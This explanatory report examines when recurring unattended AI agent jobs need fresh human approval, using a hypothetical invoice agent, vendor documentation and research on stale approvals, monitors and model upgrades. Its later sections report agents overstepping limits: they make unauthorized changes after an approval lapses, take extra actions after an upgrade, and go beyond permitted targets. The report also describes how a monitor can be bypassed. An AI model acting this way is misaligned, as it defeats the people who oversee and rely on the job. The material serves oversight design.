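# When a recurring autonomous AI job needs fresh human approval

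## What a person approves when an AI job is set to repeat

An AI agent is software in which a language model pursues a goal by taking steps in other software. It might open a file, search a database or send a message, then use the result to choose its next step. The functions an agent can call are its tools. A connector bundles the tools for one outside service, such as a mailbox or an accounting system, with the login that lets the agent use someone's account there. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching tools to language models. When an agent is about to do something its settings do not already allow, the product usually shows a permission prompt, which describes the action and offers buttons to allow or refuse it.

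Someone must be at the screen to answer a permission prompt. Many products now also let a user write instructions once and schedule an agent to carry them out every night or every week with nobody there. ChatGPT added a page for managing such tasks in June 2026 (Bonifacic, *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*, 2026), and Anthropic and Microsoft document comparable features for their agents. A saved task like this is a recurring job, and each execution of it is a run. Because nobody will be there to answer prompts during most runs, the person who sets up the job has to answer beforehand by giving a standing approval, which covers future runs as well as the present one.

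Much can happen while it stands. The vendor may replace the model, a colleague may rewrite a tool, suppliers may start sending their invoices in another format. Drift means any such change since the approval, in the agent, its tools, its data or its surroundings, whether it comes overnight or over months. Re-approval is a new decision by a person on whether, and within what limits, the job may continue. A trigger is the event, date or measurement that causes someone to seek re-approval. (Vendors also use "trigger" for the schedule or event that starts a run; below, that sense survives only in the titles of their documents.)

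### A nightly job that prepares supplier payments

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company receives its supplier invoices in a shared mailbox. At 9 p.m. each weeknight, an AI agent reads the new invoices and looks up the purchase order for each one, which is the company's record of what it ordered and at what price. If the supplier, goods and amount match, the agent prepares a payment in the accounting system. It leaves everything else in the mailbox for staff. The agent cannot send money. The next morning, an employee in the finance department reviews each prepared payment and releases or rejects it. Excluding public holidays, the job runs about 250 times a year.

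The agent has four tools. Three can only read data, one each for the mail, purchase orders, and supplier records with their bank details. The fourth creates a draft payment, and the accounting system rejects any draft above $2,000 from the agent's account. That figure is an effect ceiling, a fixed limit on what a job may do to the outside world, which only a person can raise. Enforcement by the accounting system matters because a written instruction such as "never prepare a payment above $2,000" would limit payments only as long as the model followed it. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes similar enforced limits for automated cost-saving actions, which customers can set by account, region or maximum financial impact.

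But the ceiling applies to each payment rather than to the night's total, so thirty drafts could add up to $60,000 before anyone looks. Glean, which sells AI agents for office work, recommends in *Security Best Practices for Scheduled Triggers Agents* a cap on the number of items one run may change. The invoice job has no such cap. Glean also advises against using email inboxes as a source for unattended agents, unless the customer trusts its spam and malware filters, because inboxes routinely receive unsolicited and possibly dangerous content. An agent that processes emailed invoices can't avoid that risk, because anyone who knows the address can send it text on any night.

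The owner of the job manages accounts payable. She approved it on the strength of what she could see that day:

- the instructions, about a page long, which she had written herself
- the name of a model in a menu
- the four tools and the accounts they use
- the schedule, the $2,000 ceiling and the name of the colleague who would release the payments
- the results of one trial run, on an evening with 18 invoices, of which the agent prepared 14 for payment and left four for staff; she checked all 18 against the orders and agreed with every decision

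OpenAI's *Automations* (2026), a training page for users of its coding agent Codex, recommends much the same preparation. It advises users to settle the behavior in conversation before turning it into a recurring job, and describes a good recurring job as "specific, repeatable, and easy to review." The invoice job fits that description, but the owner has evidence about only one model, one set of tools and one evening's mail. Almost none of the invoices that the agent will read over the next 250 nights existed when she approved the job. She inferred that later runs would go as the trial had gone, and drift can make that inference wrong even if nobody changes the approval.

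### One action, a whole job, and mere access

People use the word "permission" for several things that become separate when a job recurs. AWS's FinOps Agent, which investigates cloud spending, is the clearest example. It can create issues in Jira, a work tracker. According to AWS's *Task management*, when a user requests an issue in a chat, the agent shows the project, summary and description, and the user confirms or revises them before the agent creates the issue. When a scheduled job creates an issue, the agent doesn't ask for confirmation, because AWS treats setting up the job as advance authorization for every later issue.

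The action is the same in both cases, but the person approves something different. In the chat, the person reads the ticket itself. At setup the ticket doesn't exist yet, so the person can judge only the instructions that will produce it. Similarly, the owner of the invoice job approved a procedure for preparing payments, not the specific payment of $1,140 to a particular printer. She left each payment to the colleague who releases it in the morning.

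ChatGPT puts both kinds of approval on one card. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, "Allow once" covers the current action, while "Always allow", where available, covers supported future actions without repeated prompts. The two buttons are side by side and equally easy to press, and the card describes only the current action.

Access is what accounts and software make technically possible, whether or not anyone has agreed to it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate layers of control in Codex. The sandbox determines where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network, and the approval policy determines when the agent must ask. Either can change without the other. Tightening an app's permission in ChatGPT does not disconnect the app or withdraw access that the provider has already granted, and a saved approval has no effect if an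 administrator has blocked the app. If the owner of the invoice job pauses it, the agent's account in the accounting system can still create drafts until somebody closes that account.

Giving an AI access to an account can also create a recurring job. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, connecting a financial account to ChatGPT Finances may create a weekly update task that the user did not set up. Existing users may receive a one-time notification when the task appears, and they can pause or delete it.

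### How permission passes from one run to the next

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has cloud tasks, which normally run on the company's servers, and desktop tasks, which run on the user's own computer. Cloud tasks include every connector on the user's account by default, and the agent may read and write through any of them during a run. The owner has to remove the connectors the job does not need. For example, if she has already connected her calendar and company chat, a nightly invoice agent will have access to both unless she removes them in a tab of the setup form.

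She would not choose a permission mode either. Runs normally start in auto mode, where an AI classifier reviews actions in place of a person and allows or blocks those that would otherwise wait for approval. A human still gets a prompt when an action matches a rule that requires one, or after the classifier has blocked the agent repeatedly. The run then waits until someone opens it and answers.

Anthropic is unusually explicit that the saved instructions "can't act as approval or consent for actions during the run." The agent receives them as its assignment at the scheduled time and carries them out, but the schedule proves only that an authorized session on the account stored the text earlier. If an owner writes "I approve every payment you prepare" in the instructions, that sentence doesn't answer an approval prompt that comes up during a later run. She gives standing approval through the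 job's settings, which determine what connectors it has, which parts of the network it can reach, and which actions it must ask about.

Users can grant a desktop task's permissions in advance through a trial run. Anthropic suggests that the user start a new task by hand, watch for permission prompts, and select "always allow" for each. Later runs skip most of those prompts, and the user can review and revoke the saved approvals on the task's page. These approvals cover only what the trial run needed. An invoice in an unfamiliar format might lead the agent to a tool that the trial didn't use, and the run would stall until someone answered the prompt. Some tools prompt on every call and offer no "always allow" option because their makers have marked them as requiring a person.

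The agent running a desktop task can also change the task's instructions or schedule, but only if the user starts the run by hand and approves each change. This rule is about as strict as any vendor's. However, the instructions are also stored in an ordinary text file on the computer, and edits to that file take effect on the next run. Anthropic describes no approval step for these edits, so any program with write access to the folder could presumably change the job by editing the file.

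Codex goes further in removing approval prompts. OpenAI's *Automations*, the developer documentation for its recurring jobs, lists their approval setting as "never" wherever the organization's policy allows it, and otherwise as whatever the selected mode prescribes. Without prompts, the sandbox limits what a job can do. In read-only mode, attempts to change files or use the network fail. With full access, Codex may change files, run commands and use the network without asking, and OpenAI warns of elevated risk. The documentation may already be out of date. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) lists a June fix that makes scheduled automations "honor the selected approval mode," which suggests that some had not been doing so. A routine app update could change when existing jobs ask for approval, and their owners would have to read the release notes to find out.

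OpenAI tells users to test the instructions by hand before scheduling them, then review the first few outputs and adjust. This advice is sensible but limited. For the invoice job, the first five outputs all come from the same week and make up only 2 percent of a year's runs, and OpenAI names no later point for another review.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which monitors cloud services and can repair them, lets the user choose between two levels of autonomy for each task, Autonomous and Review. When the user selects Autonomous, an icon appears that opens an acknowledgment covering the agent's boundaries, the limitations of AI models, the user's responsibilities and the terms of liability. The user can also set an optional end date or maximum number of runs, so that an approval can expire automatically, as Claude Code's session-bound /loop tasks do. Anyone editing the task can change or remove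 the maximum. The task also keeps its run history through every edit, so most of the completed runs may have followed instructions that have since been replaced.

ChatGPT has the most cautious rules of the group for scheduled tasks that write to other systems. An action that sends a message or changes external data may require approval, in which case the task pauses until the user has reviewed it. Members of employer-managed workspaces do not get the "Always allow" button for such actions. Someone who receives a link to a shared task sees its instructions and schedule, creates a separate copy, and must rely on their own accounts and permissions. A colleague who took over the invoice job through a shared link would have to give their own approval.

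### What stays fixed and what other people can change

Other people can sometimes change a recurring job after its owner has saved it. On the agent platform run by Redpanda, a data-infrastructure company, each run acts on behalf of the person who created the schedule, so only that person may change the schedule, the time zone or the message sent to the agent, or resume a paused schedule. But anyone with permission to edit the agent itself can change its model, standing instructions or tools, and Redpanda's *Run an Agent on a Schedule* warns that this changes what every scheduled run does. Under these rules, an engineer with that permission could replace the model that reads the invoices in the invoice job, and the runs would continue under the owner's name, even though no colleague could move the run from nine o'clock to ten.

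The other products divide things differently, and in each of them something that the owner relied on stays outside her control.

| Product and source | Fixed until someone edits the job | Can change without the owner's action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude cloud tasks, Anthropic | Instructions, chosen model, list of connectors and code repositories, schedule | Contents of the repositories, which each run copies afresh, including skills (reusable instructions) stored there; network rules of an environment that the organization shares |
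| Claude desktop tasks, Anthropic | Schedule, folder, saved "always allow" choices; model and permission mode if the owner picked them | The model behind the menu entry "Default · Set by admin"; files in the working folder |
| Codex automations, OpenAI | Instructions, schedule, project; model if the owner picked one | The default model; the approval and sandbox modes that administrators permit; shared skills |
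| ChatGPT scheduled tasks, OpenAI | Instructions and schedule | Which models the plan and workspace offer; which apps and actions administrators allow |
| Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft | Instructions, schedule, autonomy level, any end date or run limit | The agent's memory, and the connectors and knowledge it draws on |
| AWS FinOps Agent, AWS | Instructions, schedule or starting event, advance authorization for Jira | The service itself, which AWS labels a preview and subject to change |
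| Redpanda, Redpanda | Schedule, time zone and message, which only the creator can edit | Model, standing instructions and tools |

Default model settings deserve the most scrutiny, because the model behind a menu entry can change while the entry stays the same. On the desktop version of Claude Code, a job left at "Default · Set by admin" uses whatever model the organization has set. If the computer slept through the scheduled time, the app starts one catch-up run when it next opens, and that run can use the default for the user's account instead. Two runs of the same job, a day apart, may therefore use different models even though nobody has edited anything.

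A scheduled Codex task takes its model from the user's configuration when the task starts, according to Vaughan (2026) in *GPT-5.4 Retires from Codex on 31 August*, a practitioner's guide to one such model change. The default built into the command-line version also changes quickly. In *Codex CLI v0.135 Reference*, Crosley (2026) listed GPT-5.5 as the default in June 2026, and by 2 November Crosley was listing GPT-6.1 Sol. A job set up in the summer with no model named, on a computer that received its updates, would have changed models by the autumn.

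Memory is harder to see than a model name because no menu lists it. Microsoft says its agent has an advantage over fixed scripts because its memory captures patterns over time. According to AWS, the FinOps Agent also keeps preferences, facts and corrections, and updates its memory in place when a user tells it in chat to forget one. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks, which check for changes and report them, can use information from previous runs. These features can make later runs better than the first, but they also mean that later runs start from information the owner had not seen when she approved the job.

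### What already stops a job

A recurring job can be interrupted without anyone having reconsidered it. If a Claude cloud task loses its connection to GitHub, the service that stores the code, it skips its runs for up to 72 hours. If the owner reconnects within that time, the task resumes on its own; otherwise it turns off, and she has to turn it back on. Pausing a subscription puts tasks on hold, and Anthropic may reject further runs when the usage allowance runs out. ChatGPT may pause a task that has been inactive or whose conversation the user has archived or deleted. An Azure task ends when it reaches its run limit or end date, if it has one.

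Apart from those preset limits, these are mostly failures of access or money. They show that the job cannot run at the moment, not that it should not run. A person decides whether to switch the task back on, so that decision could serve as re-approval, but Anthropic describes no step at which the owner reviews what the task does.

Some failures do not stop the job. Anthropic marks a cloud run as succeeded if the session ended without a reported failure. Blocked network requests, missing connector tools and work the agent could not complete appear only in the transcript. If the purchase-order lookup became unavailable one night, the invoice job could match no invoices and still be listed as a success in its history. Redpanda records failed, missed and skipped runs but does not notify anyone, so users have to check for them.

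In Vaughan's account, a Codex job whose configuration still named GPT-5.4 after 31 August 2026 would fail, and its owner would have to choose a successor. A job on the default setting would continue with a new model without the owner's input, so the retirement would force a review only where the owner had chosen a specific model. Advance notice helps only a little. OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a model before withdrawing it from its API, ordinarily at least six months ahead for generally available models and three for specialized variants, though perhaps only two weeks for previews. The recipient still has to work out which recurring jobs depend on the model and whether the old approvals still make sense.

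Glean comes closest to a real re-approval rule. One person builds an agent, and others subscribe to it with their own schedules and inputs. Glean's *Schedule triggers* lists changes that pause existing subscriptions until each subscriber manually reactivates the agent. For agents that follow a fixed workflow, these include adding or renaming a required input field and changing the kind of event that starts the agent. The list also includes removing a user's access and deactivating the agent. Rewording a field's description or changing its default value does not pause subscriptions. Subscribers receive emails about changes to the agent even when their subscriptions continue.

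This is a rare documented distinction between changes that reopen a decision and changes that do not, but it is based on technical requirements. A new required field pauses the job because the old subscription has no value for it. For agents that start when certain content appears, the builder can change the triggering event or edit the conditions, and active subscriptions move to the new version without anyone reactivating them. That edit may alter what the job does far more than renaming a field would. The list does not mention changing the model or rewriting the agent's instructions.

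New tools are handled slightly better. When a builder adds a tool to a Glean agent, the option to run it without confirmation is off by default, so the builder has to turn it on before the tool can act unattended. The subscriber's existing approval stays in effect. In Claude's desktop tasks, a new tool would normally prompt the owner for approval unless a saved choice or general rule covers it. Anthropic does not say what happens when a tool's behavior changes but its name stays the same.

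None of these vendors documents a rule that requires the owner of a scheduled job to approve it again when the model changes. If the purchase-order lookup in the invoice job began returning last year's prices, or a different model began reading the invoices, the agent would start at nine o'clock as usual. The first person who could notice would be the colleague releasing payments the next morning, who sees the drafts but was not there for the trial.

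## When an earlier approval no longer applies

The conditions that justified the owner's approval of the invoice job determine whether she should have to approve it again after such a change. She could have listed some of them: the four tools, the $2,000 ceiling, and a colleague who releases each payment. She took others for granted, for instance that the purchase-order lookup returns current prices and that the model in the trial would also do the later runs. An approval is stale when runs continue under it although at least one of the conditions that justified it no longer holds.

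An approval can be stale without causing harm. If the vendor's new model reads invoices better than the old one, the approval is still stale, because the owner trusted the runs on the basis of a trial of the old model.

Staleness also differs from overreach, where an agent does something its approval never covered. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, about three AI agent products. In 12 of them, the product went beyond what the person had approved, and nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In the other five, something had changed after the approval, such as the contents of a script or the policy itself, and the product still treated the approval as valid. Seventeen advisories cannot show how common either fault is, but both evidently occur in products that people use.

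Security engineers call the second pattern a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the old answer. In an example from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, a purchasing agent obtains authorization for a workflow, the user's spending limit then goes down, and the workflow continues under the old authorization. Shajari (2026) repeats this example in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, describe stale approvals as a related error in which the agent, its task or its safeguards change, rather than the file or record the program is about to alter. All of these can change over the months that a recurring job runs.

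An approval can stop applying even when the agent hasn't changed. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers a coding agent that needs to edit a second file for one step of its task. Once the tests pass and the step is over, there is no longer a reason to let it edit that file. The experiment compared two systems that granted the same permissions at the same moments, but only one withdrew them when the step ended. That system rejected all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, and the other allowed all ten. The rejections were expected, since the system was built to withdraw permissions. The more useful finding is that withdrawing them made no difference to task success in this small set of tasks.

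### The argument for asking again

The case for re-approval after a change has four premises:

1. An approval is a judgment about a particular agent doing a particular task in a particular setting.
2. The agent, the task or the setting has changed.
3. The change could alter what the job does, or the reasons for accepting what it does.
4. A person who looked again would decide better than the existing limits do by themselves.

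Many people would reject the first, because they think the owner approved an outcome and some limits: matched invoices become drafts, no draft exceeds $2,000, and a person releases the money. As long as those limits hold, changes inside the agent, such as which model reads the invoices, should concern her no more than which driver a courier company sends. This is a serious position, and adopting it would mean asking her far fewer questions.

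But the outcome view does not describe what she did. She checked 18 decisions against the purchase orders, which would have been pointless if she had been relying only on the limits. The limits would have allowed thirty drafts of $1,900, all made out to the wrong suppliers. She accepted that risk because she had seen the agent match invoices correctly. She relied on the limits to contain the worst case and on the trial to show what an ordinary night would look like. The outcome view is right about jobs whose owner would accept anything the limits allow. If an agent can only write a summary into a folder that she alone reads, its model could change every week without her needing to approve the job again.

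The second premise is hard to use because it is nearly always true: something has changed before every run, if only the invoices in the mailbox. Counting only visible changes would miss some that matter, since a vendor may alter a model without saying so. Zhang and Zhang suggest asking whether the changed part can influence a protected action, meaning one whose outside effects the approval is supposed to control. An invoice that the agent reads once and doesn't store is ordinary input. If the agent saves a rule based on that invoice and applies it on later nights, the agent itself has changed.

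The word "could" makes the third premise too broad, because nearly any change could alter something, but most do not. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured a small version of this problem. In its tests, an agent reads a database record and proposes an action, such as promoting a data snapshot for wider use, and another program changes the record before the action takes effect. Some changes make the action unsafe, as when the snapshot fails validation. Others, such as an update to an audit field, make no difference.

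The researchers tested several guards on the same actions. The strictest blocked an action if anything had changed, so it blocked all 1,600 harmless cases. A guard that compared the record's version number blocked 80 percent of them. A third checked the stated safety conditions, such as whether the snapshot was still valid and whether policy still allowed the action. It blocked none of the harmless cases and every unsafe write that those conditions covered. Zheng and colleagues then added five hazards that the conditions did not cover, and this guard missed all five.

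These were single pending actions with conditions a database can check. An owner's reasons for trusting a nightly job are rarely that precise, but the pattern probably applies there too. Checking whether those reasons still hold will prompt far fewer needless questions than checking whether anything has changed, though it will fail wherever the owner relied on something she never wrote down.

The fourth premise looks the weakest in practice. People who get many approval requests may stop reading them. Even an attentive owner may learn only that the model has a new name, and if all she can do is press the same button again, the job's limits were already providing the protection. Asking also causes delays, and a job that waits for approval over a long weekend pays suppliers late. The premise holds when the owner has something new to examine, such as the results of the old trial rerun on the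 new model, or when limits cannot settle the question, such as whether the company wants software to release its payments at all.

Something outside the agent should detect when an approval has lapsed, because agents often miss it themselves. Santos-Grueiro tested five models whose instructions permitted a change only while the approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. Partway through each task, the person in charge withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. With no signal that this had happened, GPT-5.6 Sol made the unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. In some of these runs the agent had no way of finding out, but GPT-5.6 Sol also went ahead in eight of the 14 where its ordinary reading tools could have shown that the approval no longer held. With a short factual notice, the totals fell to one for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Sonnet. An optional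 status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it in 34 runs and made the unauthorized change in only two, but Sonnet still did so in 22.

### A ceiling on effects and a list of permitted changes

Zhang and Zhang give that task to a monitor, which is software that the agent cannot modify. Every protected action must pass through it. Their model, published in July 2026, separates how much the agent may do from whether the approval still counts.

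When approving the job, the person sets three things. The effect ceiling, B, is the set of all effects the job may ever have under this approval. The active authority, P, is the part of B that the agent may use at the start. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change after which the approval is meant to remain valid.

As the work goes on, the software around the agent proposes how much authority it should have now. The monitor always accepts a reduction. It accepts an increase, or a swap of one kind of authority for another, only on evidence that the approval specified in advance, which may include good past performance. Whatever the proposal, the monitor keeps only the part that lies within the ceiling:

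P = proposed authority ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two sets. If the software around the invoice agent proposed drafts of up to $3,000, the overlap with the $2,000 ceiling would still be drafts of up to $2,000. Only a new decision by the user can replace the ceiling, B.

The monitor separately compares each change it observes with the envelope. A single unlisted change suspends the approval before the next protected action, even if everything the agent may do still lies within the ceiling. For example, switching the invoice agent to another company's model would suspend the approval unless the owner had listed such a switch, even if the agent's possible effects were unchanged. If a listed change led the software to propose more than B allows, the monitor would trim the proposal without asking anyone.

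From this Zhang and Zhang prove that no amount of change can carry the agent's effects past a ceiling the user has issued. The proof is a chain of containments. For any action a that the monitor lets through,

actual effects of a ⊆ requested effects of a ⊆ P ⊆ B

where ⊆ means "lies within". The result needs four assumptions:

- Every protected effect passes through the monitor.
- An action never has effects beyond those the monitor verified when it admitted the action.
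- All authority in use, including any that the agent hands to helper agents, lies within a ceiling that a user issued.
- The agent cannot alter the monitor.

The second assumption is more likely to fail, and Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which it does. A coding agent is allowed to run tests on its own computer. Someone adds a network tool, and the software around the agent loads it without informing the monitor. The test program's output now goes to an outside server. Each request still reads "run the tests", so the monitor admits each one, correctly under its own rules. This can happen any number of times.

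Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem bounds each effect but not the number of effects, unless the approval also sets a budget, meaning a maximum number of protected actions. It also doesn't establish that the agent is doing what the user wanted, or that two permitted effects are safe together. For example, an agent permitted to read bank details and send messages can leak the details without exceeding either permission. People who approve only outcomes and limits get a worst-case guarantee from the theorem, but the owner needs other grounds for confidence in an ordinary night's run.

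No one has measured how this model performs in deployed systems. Zhang and Zhang present it as a formalization and list what a first study should count: how often old approvals persist after a change, later actions go beyond the original effects, harmless changes suspend an approval, and users have to approve again. In October 2026, the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* still found no deployment benchmark that measured these trade-offs. The model is a clear way to write down an approval, but it includes no figures for how often an owner should expect to be asked.

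### Six kinds of change to watch for

An envelope needs categories, and Zhang and Zhang offer six. For each, they give a reason why an earlier approval may no longer apply and a typical response.

| Kind of change | What it includes | An example in the invoice job | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control state | Model, instructions, reusable skills, lasting memory | A newer model reads the invoices | Test the agent again; continue only if the change is of an approved kind |
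| Capability | Tools, logins, network access, the code behind a tool | A colleague rewrites the purchase-order lookup | Work out the possible effects afresh; reduce authority or request a narrow new approval |
| Delegation | Helper agents, or a change in one | The agent passes foreign-language invoices to a translation agent | Give the helper less authority, tied to its subtask |
| Task or phase | A move to a stage with different consequences | The job goes from preparing payments to releasing them | Put an explicit gate at the transition |
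| Trust context | Outside content that becomes lasting input | A line in a supplier's email ends up as a saved rule | Track where content came from; restrict what the agent may keep; review before high-impact effects |
| Enforcement | Approval rules, sandbox, logs, means of undoing an action | The accounting system stops rejecting drafts above $2,000 | Stop, and accept updates only by a route the agent does not control |

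The six categories overlap. For example, a supplier's sentence that becomes a saved rule changes both the trust context and the control state. A change in one category does not automatically reopen the approval. Whether it does depends on the envelope and the ceiling that the owner set. The table is most useful as a checklist on the day of approval, when the owner can still decide which changes she would want to hear about.

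Checking changes one at a time can miss two permitted changes that together allow something neither would allow alone. For example, a new software component and a later settings edit might together open a route to the network. Zhang and Zhang call this the main open problem of their model. Their fallback is to estimate, before each action, everything the agent could now bring about, and to err on the high side, which would cause some needless suspensions.

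### Asking too often and missing changes

The simplest rule ties an approval to an exact configuration. The system computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the agent's files and settings, and the approval lapses when the hash changes. Zhang and Zhang grant that this detects every change to whatever the hash covers, but they object that it rejects many harmless changes. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) places the rule at the conservative end of the possible designs because changing one byte forces a new approval, even when the changed agent can only do less than before. If the owner of the invoice job removed a tool the agent no longer needed, payments would stop until she approved the job again. If the hash covered the agent's memory, and the agent saved a note every night, every run would need a fresh approval.

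Approval needs renewing much less often if it is tied to the agent's list of tools, which rarely changes. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that contains a fingerprint of everything the agent can call. Any change to the tools cuts off access until a person or organization authorizes the agent again. Changes to memories and preferences don't affect the fingerprint. Zhou excludes this context deliberately, because it changes all the time and determines which actions the agent chooses from those its tools make possible.

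The owner of a recurring job cares mostly about the choice of action, and Zhang and Zhang argue that matching tool lists are neither necessary nor sufficient for an approval to stand. The list stays the same when the task enters a new phase, when memory turns into instructions, or when a safeguard disappears. Even a tool itself can change while the list stays the same. If a tool's code is not public, Zhou's fingerprint covers only its published description, such as its name, version and interface. If the purchase-order lookup were such a tool, it could start returning last year's prices without changing the fingerprint. Zhou's certificate also names the model, and a separate procedure repeats recorded work to detect a secret substitution, so the whole scheme detects more changes than the tool list alone.

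A transition envelope falls between these rules. Its default is sensible because it lists what may change, so an omission leads to an unnecessary question rather than an unnoticed risk. The third guard in the database tests, by contrast, let through any hazard that its conditions didn't mention. The envelope's advantage depends on the monitor noticing the change and categorizing it correctly, and on the owner writing the list. Her list might allow her own wording corrections, security updates to the four tools, and new suppliers who go through the usual purchase-order process. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing the ceiling.

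### Evidence that is still true but no longer applies

Shajari (November 2026) focuses on the evidence behind an approval. Evidence is valid if it is still sound as a record, and applicable if present conditions match those under which it can support a conclusion. It counts only while it is both. The owner's check of 18 invoices will always be an accurate record of one evening's work, but it is weak evidence about tonight's run once a different model does the reading or suppliers start billing in another currency.

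Shajari's main example is a trading agent that someone evaluated in calm markets and, based on the results, allowed to place orders on its own. The agent's order passes its checks and goes into a queue. Before another program picks it up, the market becomes far more volatile than anything in the evaluation. Nobody falsified the evaluation or edited a policy, but the evaluation no longer supports the old trading limit, so the system lowers it.

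To keep the waiting order from being sent on an outdated approval, the system gives each state of the agent's authority a number, called an epoch. The order carries epoch 41, and lowering the limit starts epoch 42. A program that compares the two numbers rejects the order, which would be sent if the program treated everything in the queue as already approved. To be reconsidered, the order must pass every check again under epoch 42.

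Two further terms limit which changes trigger a response. A change is relevant to authorization if it could affect the evidence, a condition in the policy, or permission for a particular action. It is material to authority only if a fresh assessment alters what the agent may do in general. Suppose the agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and the compliance department has specially cleared one order of $8,000. If the department withdraws the clearance, that order has to stop, but the agent's general limit stays at $10,000, so the withdrawal is relevant but not material. A jump in volatility that lowers the general limit is both relevant and material, while a new color scheme on the dashboard is neither.

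Shajari tested the design with an open-source trading program and a simulated broker:

- When the market left the conditions of the evaluation, the agent's maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and it lost permission to trade live. Both came back when the market returned to normal.
- Changing the dashboard's theme had no effect.
- An order authorized under epoch 1 and presented under epoch 2 never reached the broker.
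- With identical evidence, a cautious policy ended live trading while a more tolerant one kept it, with a limit of $5,000.

These results show that the software works as designed in one domain, when the experimenter supplies the changes and specifies in advance which evidence depends on what. They don't show whether a real system would detect the volatility in time or recognize that it mattered. The test presented the outdated order directly to the gateway, so it didn't test the queue in the example. The tests also didn't cover a change that is relevant but not material.

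In the last result, the same facts led to different permissions because the two policies tolerated different amounts of risk. Evidence alone cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, so somebody has to choose. Software can then apply that choice without asking again, at least when doing so reduces the job's authority. If the invoice job switched to a new model, for example, the software could accept only drafts below $200 until the owner had rerun her trial. Small suppliers would still be paid on time, which partly answers the complaint that asking again stops useful work. Shajari's scheme recalculates authority in this way and has no separate test of whether the original approval still applies. Zhang and Zhang would instead suspend the approval if the new model lay outside the envelope.

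### Three changes to the invoice job

Suppose the owner rewrites a clumsy sentence in her instructions, changing "Leave everything else in the mailbox" to "Do not move any other message." She means the same thing and her reasons for approving the job still hold, so the approval still applies. A check based on an exact fingerprint would require a new approval anyway, while one based on a tool list would not detect the change. An envelope that allowed her own wording corrections would let the job continue. But the edit may not be harmless, because a language model may respond to the new wording in ways she did not expect. She could check by repeating the trial on a few old invoices. If a colleague had made the edit, the trial would not be enough, because nobody with authority over the job would have confirmed that the meaning was the same.

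Suppose a new model replaces the old one, with the same four tools and the same ceiling. The approval is stale unless the owner had agreed beforehand to models of this kind, because her evidence is about how the old model reads invoices. That evidence is still valid, but it doesn't apply to the new model. This is so even in the strongest case for considering only limits, where the theorem still holds, the worst possible night is no worse than before, and a colleague reviews every draft. Zhang and Zhang do not ask for a new dialog after every model update, and the owner would learn very little here from a dialog alone. She would learn more by running the new model on the 18 invoices from the trial. An envelope could include this test in advance, allowing a newer model from the same vendor to take over once it has reached the same 18 decisions and otherwise requiring the job to wait for her.

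In the third case, the agent's model, instructions, memory and tools all stay the same. The colleague who releases the payments goes on leave, and the finance department sets the accounting system to release any draft that nobody has rejected by noon. A fingerprint of the agent and a list of its tools still match, but the call that used to create a draft now sends money. In Zhang and Zhang's terms the job has entered a new phase, and it has also lost a safeguard. The theorem offers no protection because its second assumption has failed. The agent requests a draft, but the actual effect is a payment. The owner's trial still accurately records 18 correct decisions, but she accepted the risk of a wrong one on the understanding that a person would see it before any money was sent.

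Of the three changes, this one most needs a new human decision, because no test of the agent could determine whether the company should pay suppliers without review. It is also the easiest to miss, because the employee who changed the release setting may not know that the invoice job exists, and the nine o'clock run will look the same as it did the night before.

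## How models, memory, tools and data change between runs

When an employee changes a release setting, the change leaves a record inside the company. But much of what can alter the invoice job happens elsewhere: at the model's vendor, at the firm that maintains a tool, in a supplier's billing software, or in notes the agent saves for itself. Researchers have measured the effects of several of these changes, usually by giving an agent the same tasks before and after the change.

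### The same tasks with a newer model

When a vendor replaces a model, the job's instructions, tools and limits stay the same, but the same invoice may lead to a different action. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* comes closest to rerunning a recurring job after such an upgrade. Toloka, a company that sells data for AI development and ranks models, used 711 office tasks from six fields, including airlines, logistics and manufacturing. In each task, an agent had to inspect records, read a policy, choose an action and leave a database in exactly the state an expert had specified. Every model attempted every task five times, with the same instructions, tools and settings.

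In Toloka's tests at medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 65.7 percent of attempts. Its successors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 62.0 and 57.0 percent, although both beat GPT-5.5 on most public tests of agents. In all eleven other upgrades Toloka tested within a model family, the newer model did better.

The newer models usually found the right records and then did too much. Toloka reviewed every task whose result had flipped strongly. In two-thirds of those that got worse, the agent had taken an extra action, such as opening a second ticket for the same case, or had written a wrong value. Exact duplicate calls rose from 19 percent to between 24 and 30 percent. Tool errors fell from 21 percent to between 7 and 10 percent, almost entirely because of the airline tasks, so the error log alone would have suggested an improvement. Sol's performance fell most on fairly easy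 tasks, the kind a company would probably automate, and did not fall on the hardest fifth.

Toloka collected the GPT-5.5 results in April and May and the GPT-5.6 results in July, so a hidden change in OpenAI's service could explain part of the gap. A job's owner gets the model and the service together, so the drop matters more to her than its cause. Six fields are too few to predict the effect in another, such as accounts payable. Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 overall but better in manufacturing, so the effect varied even among the six.

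An upgrade can also remove a serious danger that would remain if the owner kept the older model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a test of whether models go beyond their permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

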